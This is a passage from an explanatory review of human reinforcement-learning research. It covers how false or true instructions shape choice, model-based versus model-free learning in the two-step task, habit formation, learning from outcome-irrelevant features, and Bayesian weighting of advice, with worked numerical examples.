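Once people have had time to learn for themselves, a wrong instruction can hurt more than a correct one helps. In the earlier example of two options that win 70% and 30% of the time, a learner who knows these values and has a temperature of 0.2 picks the better option 88% of the time without any instruction. A fixed choice bonus of 0.3 raises that to 97% if the instruction recommends the better option, but lowers it to 62% if it recommends the worse one. At the start, when the learner values both options equally,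 the same bonus moves the choice of the better option from 50% to 82% or to 18%, so the benefit and the harm are equal.

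## Does an instruction act on habits or on goal-directed choice?

Explaining how a task works mainly strengthens goal-directed choice. An explanation may also change what people learn from rewards, but there is little evidence that it weakens habits. Most of the experiments behind these conclusions used true explanations of a task's layout, such as which key usually led where, and didn't test false claims that an option was good.

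The main models of false instructions contain a single trial-and-error process, which updates a learned value after each outcome. According to the dual-system account, people and other animals have two learning systems. Model-free learning stores action values built up directly from past rewards, while model-based learning works out those values from knowledge of what leads to what. Researchers usually link model-free learning to habits and model-based learning to goal-directed control, though the match is only approximate.

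Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, describe a student who goes to the campus cafeteria for lunch and happens to find a stall with delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-based learner would go to the café, because the food came from there. A model-free learner would go back to the cafeteria, because going there led to a good lunch.

### Making a reward worthless

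Psychologists developed the devaluation test to find out whether an animal acts out of habit. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the rat ill after it eats the same food somewhere else, until it no longer wants any. The rat then goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from the food's bad taste that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A rat that presses less must therefore be using what it already knows about the outcome of pressing, while a rat that presses as much as before seems to be acting out of habit.

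In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 food pellets pressed the lever less once the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pellets kept pressing. Long practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. But Collins and Cockburn point out that continued pressing doesn't prove an action is a habit, because a goal-directed animal could also keep pressing if it has the wrong idea of what leads to what, has not updated its goal, or makes a mistake in planning.

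To explain the effect of practice, Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain tracks how uncertain its model-based and model-free estimates are and acts on the more certain one. Model-based learning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the food changes the value of every action that leads to it. But planning several steps ahead introduces errors that don't disappear with practice. Model-free values are unreliable at first but become accurate after many repetitions if the rewards stay the same. Control should therefore pass from model-based to model-free learning as training goes on.

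This proposal also suggests that an instruction should make model-based learning take control sooner, because someone who hears how a task works has a reliable model immediately. A false explanation should have the same effect on anyone who believes it.

### The two-step task

The devaluation test measures a single change at the end of training. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which can show the influence of both kinds of learning from one trial to the next. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes the design. People first choose between two options, each of which leads to one place 70% of the time and to another place 30% of the time. There they choose between two more options and either win or don't. The chances of winning change slowly, so people have to keep learning.

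Suppose option X usually leads to the red place and option Y usually leads to the blue place. A player chooses X, lands in the blue place, the rare result, and wins. For simplicity, each place has a single option, every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2.

A model-free learner credits the win to its first choice, X. The value of X rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while Y stays at 0.5, so the learner now prefers X.

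A model-based learner credits the win to the blue place, whose value rises to 0.6, and then works out how good each option is at getting there:

value of X = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of Y = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This learner now prefers Y, the option that has just gone unchosen, because it is the better way to reach the blue place. With a temperature of 0.2, the softmax rule gives these chances of choosing X again after each kind of trial:

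| What happened after choosing X | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual place, win | 62% | 55% |
| Rare place, win | 62% | 45% |
| Usual place, no win | 38% | 45% |
| Rare place, no win | 38% | 55% |

The model-free learner's next choice depends only on whether the last trial paid. The model-based learner's next choice depends on the combination of payment and place. Researchers look for these patterns in people's choices, and they also fit a model that mixes the two values with a weight, w:

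value of X = w × (model-based value of X) + (1 − w) × (model-free value of X)

The weight ranges from 0 (purely model-free choice) to 1 (purely model-based choice). In the example, a player with a weight of 0.39 values X at about 0.57 and Y at about 0.53, so chooses X again 56% of the time. The player would need a weight above about 0.71 to prefer Y.

The 17 people in Daw and colleagues' study had a median weight of 0.39 on model-based control, and most later studies also found a mixture of model-based and model-free control. However, *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people hardly any incentive to plan in a model-based way.

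### What people are told about the task

Experimenters usually explain the two-step task at length before it starts. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that many people misunderstand the explanation, and that this makes them look partly model-free.

They came to this idea by accident. According to a blog post about the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had designed a two-step task to study habits and found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story that gave every event a cause. In one version, people flew to one of two mountains on magic carpets, and in the other they travelled by spaceship. The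 story also explained why they sometimes ended up in the wrong place.

A conference poster gives the results for 45 people who did one of the two versions (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018). It compares them with Daw and colleagues' participants and with 206 people in a later study by Kool and colleagues:

| Version | Median weight | Middle half of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daw and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
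| Kool and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The new versions kept the original task's probabilities, so planning was no easier and brought no more reward. But different people did each version, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

The remaining model-free influence could come from people misunderstanding the task. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated purely model-based learners with wrong beliefs about the task, and the standard analysis classified them as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning. One learner believed that choosing a particular first option brought bad luck, halving the chances of winning at the second step. Another had a learning rate of 0.8 after reaching the usual place but 0.2 after reaching the rare one, as someone might if they dismissed rare trips as flukes.

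In the example, when X leads to the usual red place and the learner wins, a learning rate of 0.8 raises the value of the red place from 0.5 to 0.9. The value of X becomes 0.78 and that of Y becomes 0.62, so the learner chooses X again 69% of the time. After no win in the red place, it chooses X again 31% of the time. After the rare place, where the learning rate is 0.2, it repeats X 45% of the time following a win and 55% following no win, as in the table. Averaged over the two places, the learner repeats its choice 57% of the time after a win and 43% after no win. In the standard analysis, that gap counts as a sign of model-free learning, although the learner plans every choice.

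In simulations from *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity*, learners who were too quick to revise their beliefs about where each option led also reproduced the mixed pattern that Daw and colleagues had found. Conversely, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free learner look model-based.

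The spaceship results provide a more direct test, because different pictures at the start of a trial could stand for the same choice. A win had about as much influence on the next trial when the picture changed as when it stayed the same, which suggests that people were acting on what the pictures meant. If rewards had strengthened a link between a picture and a response, a win should have had less influence when the picture changed.

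Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 59 students in each condition. They confirmed that the better instructions made people more model-based, but rewards still had a separate effect of the kind that model-free learning predicts. This effect was stronger when each option stayed on the same side, which helped people link it with a particular key, than when the options swapped sides at random, as in the original version. Excluding students who answered questions about the task wrongly made no real difference, so obvious misunderstandings can't explain the effect, though students could answer correctly and still hold a mistaken belief that the questions didn't cover.

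### Learning the task without an explanation

Feher da Silva and Hare improved the instructions, whereas Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) removed nearly all of them in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*. They told people only that the arrow keys controlled the screen and that a picture of a coin meant money. Pressing the up or down key lit a circle on the left or right, and pressing the left or right key to match sometimes produced a coin. The up and down keys each lit their usual circle 80% of the time. Usually, one circle produced a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better side occasionally switched.

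The main analysis covered 67 healthy volunteers, who each completed four 300-trial sessions in one day. In the first session, they chose almost exactly as a model-free learner would. From the start, getting a coin led them to repeat the up or down key they had just pressed, regardless of which circle had lit.

They had still learned something about the layout. In the first session, they pressed the second key after an average of 399 milliseconds when the usual circle lit and 514 milliseconds when the rare one did, so they were prepared for the usual circle before they used that knowledge to choose.

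By the third session, only ten of the 67 participants showed clear signs of model-based choice. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the others before the fourth session. Of these, 21 became model-based, compared with one of the 16 who heard no explanation.

All the volunteers in New York received the explanation but only some of those in Lisbon did, so the two groups weren't fully comparable. But this is unlikely to account for such a large difference, because the people who received the explanation had been slower to work the task out for themselves. Before the explanation, only three of these 44 people had become model-based, compared with seven of the 23 who didn't receive it.

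Hurrying doesn't explain the model-free choices either. The researchers made another 20 people wait a second before each key press, and only three of them were clearly model-based by the third session.

An explanation also has to be simple enough to use. In a harder version of the task, the circle that each key usually led to changed from time to time, and explaining this did not make people detectably more model-based.

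Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and repetitive behaviour. Earlier studies had found them less model-based than other people. Without an explanation, the 46 people with the disorder did not learn to plan as much as the healthy volunteers did. After the explanation, 15 of the 41 who had still been model-free became model-based. This share was lower than among the healthy volunteers, but the explanation's effect on model-based choice did not differ significantly between the groups. Part of the apparent weakness in planning among people with the disorder may therefore be difficulty working out a task on their own.

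The explanation's effect on model-free learning was less certain. The model-free influence on choice fell among people who heard the explanation, but not significantly more than among people who heard nothing. The explanation did change which events model-free learning drew on. Changes in the value of the up or down key had depended mostly on the coin, but afterwards they depended more on the value of the circle the key had led to. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues think people had begun to treat the left and right circles as distinct situations with separate values. If so, an explanation can change what people learn from rewards without changing how much any one reward counts.

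### Can both studies be right?

The two studies' main results are compatible. Feher da Silva and Hare show what people do with a clear explanation of the task, and Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues show what most people do without one. In both studies, people who know how the task works plan more. The two research teams disagree about why people look model-free when they don't plan, and about whether model-free learning is involved at all.

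Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the apparent model-free learning is real. First, Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated learners with wrong beliefs responded strongly to the combination of reward and place, but real people in the first session did not clearly do so. Second, the effect of coins appeared almost immediately, and it seems unlikely that everyone would instantly form a wrong theory that produced the same pattern as model-free learning. They also fitted three models of planning with mistaken beliefs, and all three did worse than the standard models.

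But one wrong theory is so simple that people could form it straight away. Someone new to the task may assume that coins depend directly on the up and down keys and that the circles at the sides are irrelevant. A planner with that belief would repeat a key after getting a coin and switch after a miss, just as a model-free learner would, so the two-step task can't distinguish between them. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that planning with a wrong model could explain some of the behaviour in later sessions, and that their study is only indirect evidence about the original task.

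A devaluation test could help tell planning from habit, because someone who plans would stop pressing for a coin that had become worthless. In 2015, Gillan and colleagues gave the same people a devaluation test and the two-step task. Those who were more model-based in the two-step task were better at dropping an action when its outcome lost its value, but the strength of people's model-free learning did not predict how habitual they were. So someone with a low model-based weight may plan poorly without having strong habits.

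Both studies gave people accurate explanations, so they can't show what happens when an explanation is wrong. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the biases seen with false praise also affect how people learn the layout of a task. An experimenter could swap the usual destinations in the explanation and see whether people keep planning with the wrong layout. If they did, model-based learning would cause the mistake, and model-free learning, which doesn't use the layout, might help correct it.

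The same reversal may apply to the symbol task. A person can use the belief that a certain symbol is the best to make a goal-directed choice, even when the belief is false. If model-free learning correctly records the symbol's losses, the two kinds of learning favor different choices, and the person follows the instruction whenever they give it more weight. This is close to the choice-bias account. If the belief also changes what model-free learning records, the result is closer to the learning-bias account. The dual-system account therefore allows for either a choice bias or a learning bias.

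### Why habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

If long practice turns actions into habits, people who have practised for longer should do worse on the devaluation test. A 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to confirm this. People pressed keys for snacks, then ate one snack until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

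In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to produce habits in this way, and none showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the value of an outcome. In 2022, four laboratories published a joint attempt, having preregistered their methods and analysis (fixed them in advance). They also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

These failures don't show that people have no habits. People may act on habit mostly when they are busy or distracted, and participants in an experiment are paying attention. Experimenters also often devalue an outcome by telling people that it no longer earns points, whereas a rat learns that a food has lost its value by getting ill. Being told this gives participants good reason to think about outcomes.

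Time pressure makes human habits easier to see. In a 2019 study, Hardwick and colleagues trained people to press a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. People with days of practice could press the new keys correctly when they had time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within about half a second. They still had the habit when given more time, but could usually stop it before responding.

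A person who has followed a bad rule for days may fully accept a correction and still follow the old rule when rushed. An experimenter who lets people take their time would conclude that the correction had worked.

Practice on the two-step task can have the opposite effect to the one Adams found in rats. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers became slightly more model-based over three sessions. The researchers suggest two reasons, both consistent with Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal. The volunteers began without knowing the layout, so their models were unreliable at first, and the payoffs kept changing, so their model-free values never became very accurate.

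### Learning without running values

The dual-system account still assumes that one of the two systems keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Two recent studies cast doubt on whether people rely on such an estimate at all, at least in some common tasks.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures, and the feedback was always truthful. People can hold two or three pictures in working memory, but six are usually too many.

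With three keys, each picture has two wrong answers, so which wrong key a person presses is informative. Suppose someone has already pressed the left key for a picture twice and the middle key once, and both are wrong. A learner who keeps a running value for each key should find the left key less attractive, so any further mistake should more often be the middle key.

With few pictures, people avoided their earlier errors in this way. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that went up to six. In two of the data sets, people late in learning were more likely to repeat an old error than to make the other error. Random choice can't explain this pattern, because enough randomness to produce it would also have made people much worse at finding the right key.

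None of the models that combined working memory with value learning reproduced these errors. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture, whether the response turns out to be right or wrong:

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

If a key has a strength of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, pressing it raises the strength to 0.6 even when the answer is wrong. A value learner would lower it to 0.4. In the fitted model, a wrong answer could raise the strength less than a right one, but never lowered it.

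A habit process that ignores outcomes can't learn anything useful alone, and it performed at chance in Collins's simulations. But working memory helps people choose correctly some of the time, and the habit process then makes those correct choices more likely. In simulations with only two options, the habit process developed preferences much like those of a value learner, so a researcher could easily mistake it for value learning in such tasks.

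Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, came to a related conclusion with a different task. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time between 1 and 100 points. They tested how well various models predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

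| Model | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Best standard model with running values | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update formula | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Updates can depend on a memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

When Eckstein and colleagues replaced the standard equations with neural networks that could learn any rule, the networks learned something close to the standard rule, and predictions improved only slightly. The standard rule was therefore about as good as possible for a learner that keeps only one running value per option. Larger improvements came only when the model could store more information.

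The best of these models also used each reward to compute a new value, rather than adjusting the old one in small steps. The memory of earlier rewards determined how sensitive the new value was to the number of points. Participants were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff had just risen than with one whose payoff had just fallen. This model reproduced that pattern, whereas the standard model predicted the reverse.

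*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a similar result. A program that searched for simple descriptions of people's choices found one in which the latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value. The search used the data from Eckstein and colleagues' experiment, so it adds less support than a result from new data would.

### What this means for false instructions

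The learning-bias account assumes that people learn a value that an instruction can distort. If they learn no such value, or if it has little influence on their choices, their behaviour needs a different explanation.

A false instruction could have a lasting effect by building a habit that ignores outcomes. Someone who believes the instruction often chooses the recommended symbol at first, and each choice strengthens the habit, whether it wins or loses. The person may go on preferring the symbol after they stop believing the instruction, even if they never overestimated how often it wins.

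Tardiff and colleagues' results allow a rough check. During training, a typical participant chose the falsely praised symbol, D, on about 57% of the trials where it appeared, and the equally poor symbol F on about 34%. Suppose that habit strength equals these shares, that it carries over to new pairs of symbols, and that the temperature is 0.2. Participants should then choose D over F in the test about 76% of the time, not far below the actual 83%. But they should choose A or E over D about 70% of the time, and they did so only 53% of the time. Repetition could therefore account for much of the preference for D over F, but the instruction seems to have made D more attractive in some other way too.

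A tendency to repeat past choices can also be mistaken for a learning bias, just as it can for a confirmation bias in people who have had no instruction. None of the four models that Tardiff and colleagues compared had a term for this tendency, so their comparison can't rule out that explanation. This is less of a problem for the choice-bias account, because a bonus at the moment of choice could be added to a remembered outcome or a habit as easily as to a running value.

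However, there is a reasonable case for value learning. Six of Collins's seven data sets come from a task in which people need only one correct answer to learn which key goes with a picture, so they have little need to average over many outcomes. The symbol task does require averaging, because even the best symbol sometimes loses. Collins found the same result in a version with unreliable feedback, but it had only 34 participants, and the right key was still rewarded 77% or 92% of the time. In Eckstein and colleagues' experiment, the payoffs drift, which makes recent memories more useful than long averages, whereas the symbols' win rates never change.

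Collins's analysis does not rule out value learning. A model that added value learning to working memory and habit fitted worse than the model without it, but could still reproduce the pattern of errors. Collins also points out that people's choices agree with standard accounts of value learning when they are tested later without feedback, long after working memory could help. The test phase of the symbol task, which provided much of the evidence about false instructions, also withholds feedback.

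To explain prediction errors in the brain, Collins suggests that the striatum may learn values that have little influence on behaviour in many experiments, or that it supports a more deliberate kind of learning than researchers have assumed. Dopamine signals that strengthen repeated actions regardless of reward, like those recorded in mice, could support the habit process.

Some researchers use the standard value equation to describe behaviour without assuming that the brain computes it. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* models a running value alongside an outcome-insensitive habit, and treats the value as probably reflecting some working memory too. Used this way, a learning-bias model can summarise how a false instruction changes people's responses to wins and losses, but it can't show whether the instruction acted on values, memories or habits.

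An experiment could separate values from habits by having the computer make the choices during training, so that everyone saw the praised symbol and an equally poor one the same number of times, with the same wins and losses. If people still preferred the praised symbol in the test, a habit of choosing it could not be the reason. If the preference disappeared, it would probably have depended on people's own earlier choices.

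## Can people avoid learning from what they are told to ignore?

People can mostly ignore a feature once they know it is irrelevant, but rewards linked to it still influence them a little. If choosing the left option was just rewarded, they become slightly more likely to choose the left again, even when they know the computer places the options at random. Unlike the false praise in other experiments, which rewards could have corrected, the instruction here is true, and learning from rewards causes the mistakes.

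Researchers call this outcome-irrelevant learning: giving value to a feature of an action that the learner knows can't affect the outcome. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2021), in *Assigning the right credit to the wrong action*, compare it to the behaviour of Skinner's pigeons. The pigeons received food at regular intervals whatever they did, and came to repeat whatever they had been doing just before it arrived. One took to hopping from its right foot to its left in a corner of the cage. Unlike the pigeons, people can be told that such an action has no effect.

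### Early evidence

*Credit assignment to state-independent task representations* (Shahar, Moran and colleagues, 2019) found the effect in 769 people aged 14 to 24 who did the two-step task. Pictures appeared on the left or right at random, and people chose one by pressing the key for that side. Only the picture affected the chance of a reward. When the second step offered a different pair of pictures from the trial before, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to press the same key if it had just earned a reward. The effect also carried over from the second step of one trial to the first step of the next, so people had attached some value to the key itself. It did not shrink with practice, and it was weaker in people who planned more.

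Some of these people may have misunderstood the task. Ben-Artzi, Luria and Shahar (2022), in *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, therefore made 174 people pass a quiz on which features predicted reward. The participants still repeated their previous key press 48% of the time after a reward and 45% after no reward, even though the cards on offer had changed.

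### The 2026 experiments

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, a set of four preregistered experiments. In the first, 504 people repeatedly chose between two of four colours, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. Each colour had its own slowly drifting chance of earning a coin, and coins counted towards a cash bonus. The experimenters told everyone that position didn't matter, and nobody could start until they had answered all ten quiz questions correctly.

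About half the participants also heard a story that explained why position was irrelevant. In the story, two coloured leaves fall from a magic tree, the wind blows them left or right, and a wizard who cares only about colour buys one for a potion. Feher da Silva and Hare had found that stories like this help people understand the two-step task.

Suppose someone chooses a red leaf on the left and wins a coin, and the next trial offers blue and yellow. The win gives no information about blue or yellow, so it should not affect which side the person chooses. But on trials like this, people who had heard the story chose the same side 47% of the time after a reward and 44% after no reward. With plain instructions, the figures were 48% and 43%. All four figures are below 50% because people tended to switch sides whether or not they had won. The story may have slightly reduced the effect of reward,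 but the difference between the groups was uncertain.

The table gives the results of all four experiments. A λ (lambda) of 1 would mean that people completely ignored the irrelevant feature. The percentage-point figures for the second experiment are approximate conversions from odds.

| Experiment | People | Irrelevant feature | Extra repetition after a reward | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
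| 1, plain instructions | 250 | Position | 5 points | 0.87 |
| 1, story | 254 | Position | 3 points | 0.94 |
| 2, first day | 158 | Position | About 5 points | 0.89 |
| 2, third day | 158 | Position | About 10 points | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Colour | 14 points | 0.59 |
| 4A | 129 | Position | 6 points | 0.88 |
| 4B | 190 | Colour | 12 points | 0.78 |

The second experiment tested whether people just needed more experience. They made 200 choices a day for three days, with the same colours throughout and the instructions and quiz repeated each day. The effect of a reward on the next choice of side grew. λ also fell, but the fall could easily be due to chance, so people may not have been giving position more weight. They may instead have become more consistent in their choices, which would make the influence of any learned value easier to see.

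In the third experiment, reward depended on the position people chose, not the colour. Two of four positions held coloured leaves, such as orange and blue, and the other two held green leaves that nobody could choose, so people had to look at the colours to see which positions were available. Even though colour had no effect on reward, they chose the same colour again 61% of the time after a reward and 47% of the time after no reward. The estimate of λ is imprecise (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78), but the effect on repetition was clearly larger than in the experiments where position was irrelevant. The story may be part of the reason, since it is hard to believe that a wizard would buy coloured leaves without caring about their colour.

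An earlier study by Rmus, Zou and Collins had found no such effect for colour. Ben-Artzi and colleagues point out that people in that study could choose without looking at the colours. They suggest that people learn about any feature they need to make a choice, even if it is unrelated to the reward.

In the first three experiments, the chosen leaf stayed on the screen while the coin appeared. People might therefore have come to like a side or colour just from seeing it with a reward, as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a signal with food. In the fourth experiment, both leaves disappeared after the choice, and half a second later the coin appeared alone in the centre. The effect remained for both position and colour, so seeing the feature and the coin together can't fully explain the effect.

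Ben-Artzi and colleagues also reanalysed data from 50 people who had done a story version of the two-step task, whose instructions explained that position was irrelevant. They too were more likely to choose the same position again after a reward.

### How an irrelevant position can change a choice

The researchers' model keeps a learned value for each colour and another for each position, and updates both after every result with the standard learning rule. When position is the irrelevant feature, the model combines the two values like this:

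total value of an option = λ × value of its colour + (1 − λ) × value of its position

If λ is 0.5, colour and position count equally. The model has separate terms for repeating or switching regardless of reward, so a habit of pressing the same key isn't counted as learning. It predicted people's choices better than a version with λ fixed at 1.

This example uses a λ of 0.89, the estimate for the first day of the second experiment. Red has a learned value of 0.55 and appears on the left, which has a value of 0.3 because recent choices there have mostly lost. Blue has a value of 0.50 and appears on the right, which has a value of 0.8 after a lucky run.

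red on the left: 0.89 × 0.55 + 0.11 × 0.3 ≈ 0.52

blue on the right: 0.89 × 0.50 + 0.11 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53

The learner now slightly prefers blue, the worse colour. With a temperature of 0.2, it chooses blue 51% of the time, compared with 44% if it ignored position.

A single reward has a smaller effect. With a learning rate of 0.2, a position's value ends up 0.2 higher after a win than after a loss. Position has a weight of 0.11, so the total value of the option in that position differs by 0.022. That changes the chance of choosing it by about 3 percentage points, which is close to the change in the first experiment.

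### What it costs

Position can reverse the learner's preference only when the colours are almost equally good. In the example, the positions differ by 0.5, which outweighs a difference of about 0.06 between the colours. Mistakes between such similar colours also lose the fewest coins. If the learned colour values are correct, each wrong choice loses 0.05 coins on average, and position causes an extra wrong choice on about 7% of such trials. The learner therefore loses about one coin every 270 such trials.

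People with a lower λ chose the better option less often and earned smaller bonuses. The correlation between λ and accuracy was 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. But people with a lower λ also tended to choose more randomly, which would have cost them money anyway, so these correlations probably exaggerate the harm from a low λ itself. In Ben-Artzi and colleagues' simulations, giving weight to an irrelevant feature did lower accuracy, but many of the simulated learners gave it far more weight than most people do.

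### Other explanations

Inattention can't explain the effect, because someone who presses keys at random is no more likely to repeat a position after a reward than after a loss. To check this, Ben-Artzi and colleagues simulated learners who ignored position and chose randomly on a third of trials, and these learners did not show the effect.

Mistrust is harder to rule out. People knew the correct answer on the quiz, but they may not have believed it, since psychologists sometimes lie to participants, as in the experiments with false praise. If the effect came from a suspicion that position mattered, it should have faded over hundreds of trials, and it did not fade over three days. Yet people could have kept seeing patterns in lucky runs. Ben-Artzi and colleagues accept that some participants may have misunderstood the task. The abstract of a preprint of *Automatic value learning results in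 counterproductive human behavior* called the process model-free, but the published abstract doesn't use that label.

People may also use position to break ties. If two colours seem equally good, choosing the side that was rewarded last time does no harm and saves the trouble of choosing at random. If people use position only in this way, its influence should disappear when one colour is clearly better. In the λ model, position has the same influence on the odds of a choice however much the colours differ. Researchers could test which is right by comparing the influence of position in close choices and easy ones.

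People may also be able to ignore position completely but not find it worth the effort. This is plausible because they lose little by making mistakes in the example. An experimenter could increase the penalty for mistakes and see whether people stop making them.

Even if the effect is automatic, people may be remembering the last time they chose that side and what happened, rather than learning a running value for each position. A reward from two trials earlier had about half the effect of the latest one, and a reward from three trials earlier had no clear effect. This pattern fits either a fast-changing value or a memory of recent trials. A habit could also produce the effect, but only if rewarded choices strengthened it more than unrewarded ones, as Collins's model allows.

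### Who is better at ignoring it?

Working memory capacity is the best-studied predictor. Ben-Artzi and colleagues measured it by briefly showing people four or eight coloured squares, then asking whether a single square had changed colour. People with higher capacity gave less weight to position. The correlation with λ was 0.25 among 453 people in the first experiment and 0.38 among 135 in the second, so capacity explained about 6% and 14% of the differences between people. Random choice and overall accuracy did not account for the link.

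People with more working memory may be better at keeping in mind what they should ignore. If so, filling up their working memory should make the effect stronger. In the 2022 experiment, people had to remember up to four coloured squares while they chose cards, but the effect did not clearly change. Remembering the squares may have used a different part of working memory from the one that handles positions and key presses. Or working memory may not be the cause, since people with a high capacity also tend to do well on reasoning tests.

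In the 2021 study of 514 healthy young people, those who reported more compulsive washing, checking and grooming learned more from irrelevant keys. *Your Brain Is Probably Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Bar-Ilan University's 2026 article on a related study, reports that people with an autism diagnosis learned less from irrelevant positions than other people. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that learning from irrelevant features causes compulsive behaviour or that being autistic prevents such learning.

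### How instructions can be both powerful and incomplete

A false instruction about a symbol can influence people's choices more than hundreds of trials of feedback, yet people still learn something about position after being given a true instruction about it. These results are compatible because an instruction can control most of people's choices while they continue to learn from rewards.

In both kinds of experiment, the instruction had more influence than any single reward. Tardiff and colleagues' participants chose the falsely praised symbol over an equally poor one at odds of 4.86 to one. In the first experiment with coloured leaves, a reward raised the odds of choosing the same side again by only 14% to 21%. With a λ of 0.89, people gave colour about eight times as much weight as position. However, every participant heard that position was irrelevant, and people might have given it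 little weight anyway, so the experiments can't show how much of this difference came from the instruction.

The brain may also learn about rewards in several ways at once. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-guided learning with and without causal attribution*, found separate learning mechanisms in the brain, only one of which used people's knowledge of what caused their rewards. An instruction could guide that mechanism while the others kept linking rewards with whatever happened around the same time.

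These experiments leave open whether an instruction to ignore something reduces what people learn about it or only how much they use it. The λ model matches the choice-bias account because the researchers built it to learn about position normally and give it less weight only when choosing. A learner that instead credited the position with about an eighth of each coin, then gave that smaller value full weight, could make exactly the same choices at a slightly higher temperature.

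If people do keep learning about features they don't use, this may help them when circumstances change. Ben-Artzi and colleagues give the example of an apple picker who rightly ignores leaf shape until a disease makes it a sign of bad fruit. A picker who had kept track of leaf shape all along could notice the change sooner. In simulations reported in *Outcome-Irrelevant and State-Independent Learning Mechanisms in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Ben-Artzi and Shahar (2024) found that learning from irrelevant features could be an advantage after unexpected changes but was harmful when conditions stayed the same.

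## How should a learner weigh advice against its own experience?

A learner should treat advice as evidence, give it more weight if the adviser is reliable, and rely on it less as its own results build up. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for updating beliefs, shows how to do this. For each possibility, such as "this option wins 30% of the time", the learner multiplies three numbers:

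belief afterwards ∝ prior belief × probability of the results × probability of the advice

The prior belief is how likely the possibility seemed at the start. The other two numbers are the probabilities of the results and of the advice if the possibility were true. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the learner then scales the products to add up to 1.

### Advice as imagined results

For an option that either wins or loses, a learner can apply Bayes' rule by counting. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a learner who counts each option's wins and losses and estimates its chance of winning as the number of wins divided by the total. A learner who knows nothing about an option can start with one imagined win and one imagined loss, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

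Suppose another learner hears that the option is good and treats this advice as 8 imagined wins and 2 imagined losses, so its estimate starts at 0.8. The option really wins 30% of the time. After 6 real wins and 14 real losses, the advised learner has 14 wins out of 30, so its estimate is 0.47, while the estimate of the learner without advice is 0.32. After 60 real wins in 200 trials, the advised learner's estimate has also fallen to 0.32.

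In the standard learning model, a high starting value soon loses its influence because the learning rate stays the same. Here the learning rate falls as the counts grow. The advised learner's rate is 1/11 for the first result, compared with 1/3 for the other learner, and falls to 1/31 after 20 results. Advice therefore raises the first estimate and makes the learner slower to change it. The imagined results make up half the total after ten trials and a third after 20, but only 5% after 200.

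### A learner who never reaches the truth

Now suppose a learner receives the same advice but counts every win from the recommended option as two wins and every loss as half a loss:

| Real results | No advice | Advice, fair counting | Advice, distorted counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 wins, 14 losses | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 60 wins, 140 losses | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
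| 600 wins, 1,400 losses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The distorted estimate settles at 0.63, as it did for the learning-bias learner with a factor of 2, and more experience does not bring it down to 0.30.

Rabin and Schrag (1999) studied a similar problem in *First Impressions Matter*. Their learner has to decide which of two hypotheses is true, and sometimes misreads evidence against the one it currently favours as evidence for it. The learner doesn't know about these mistakes and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

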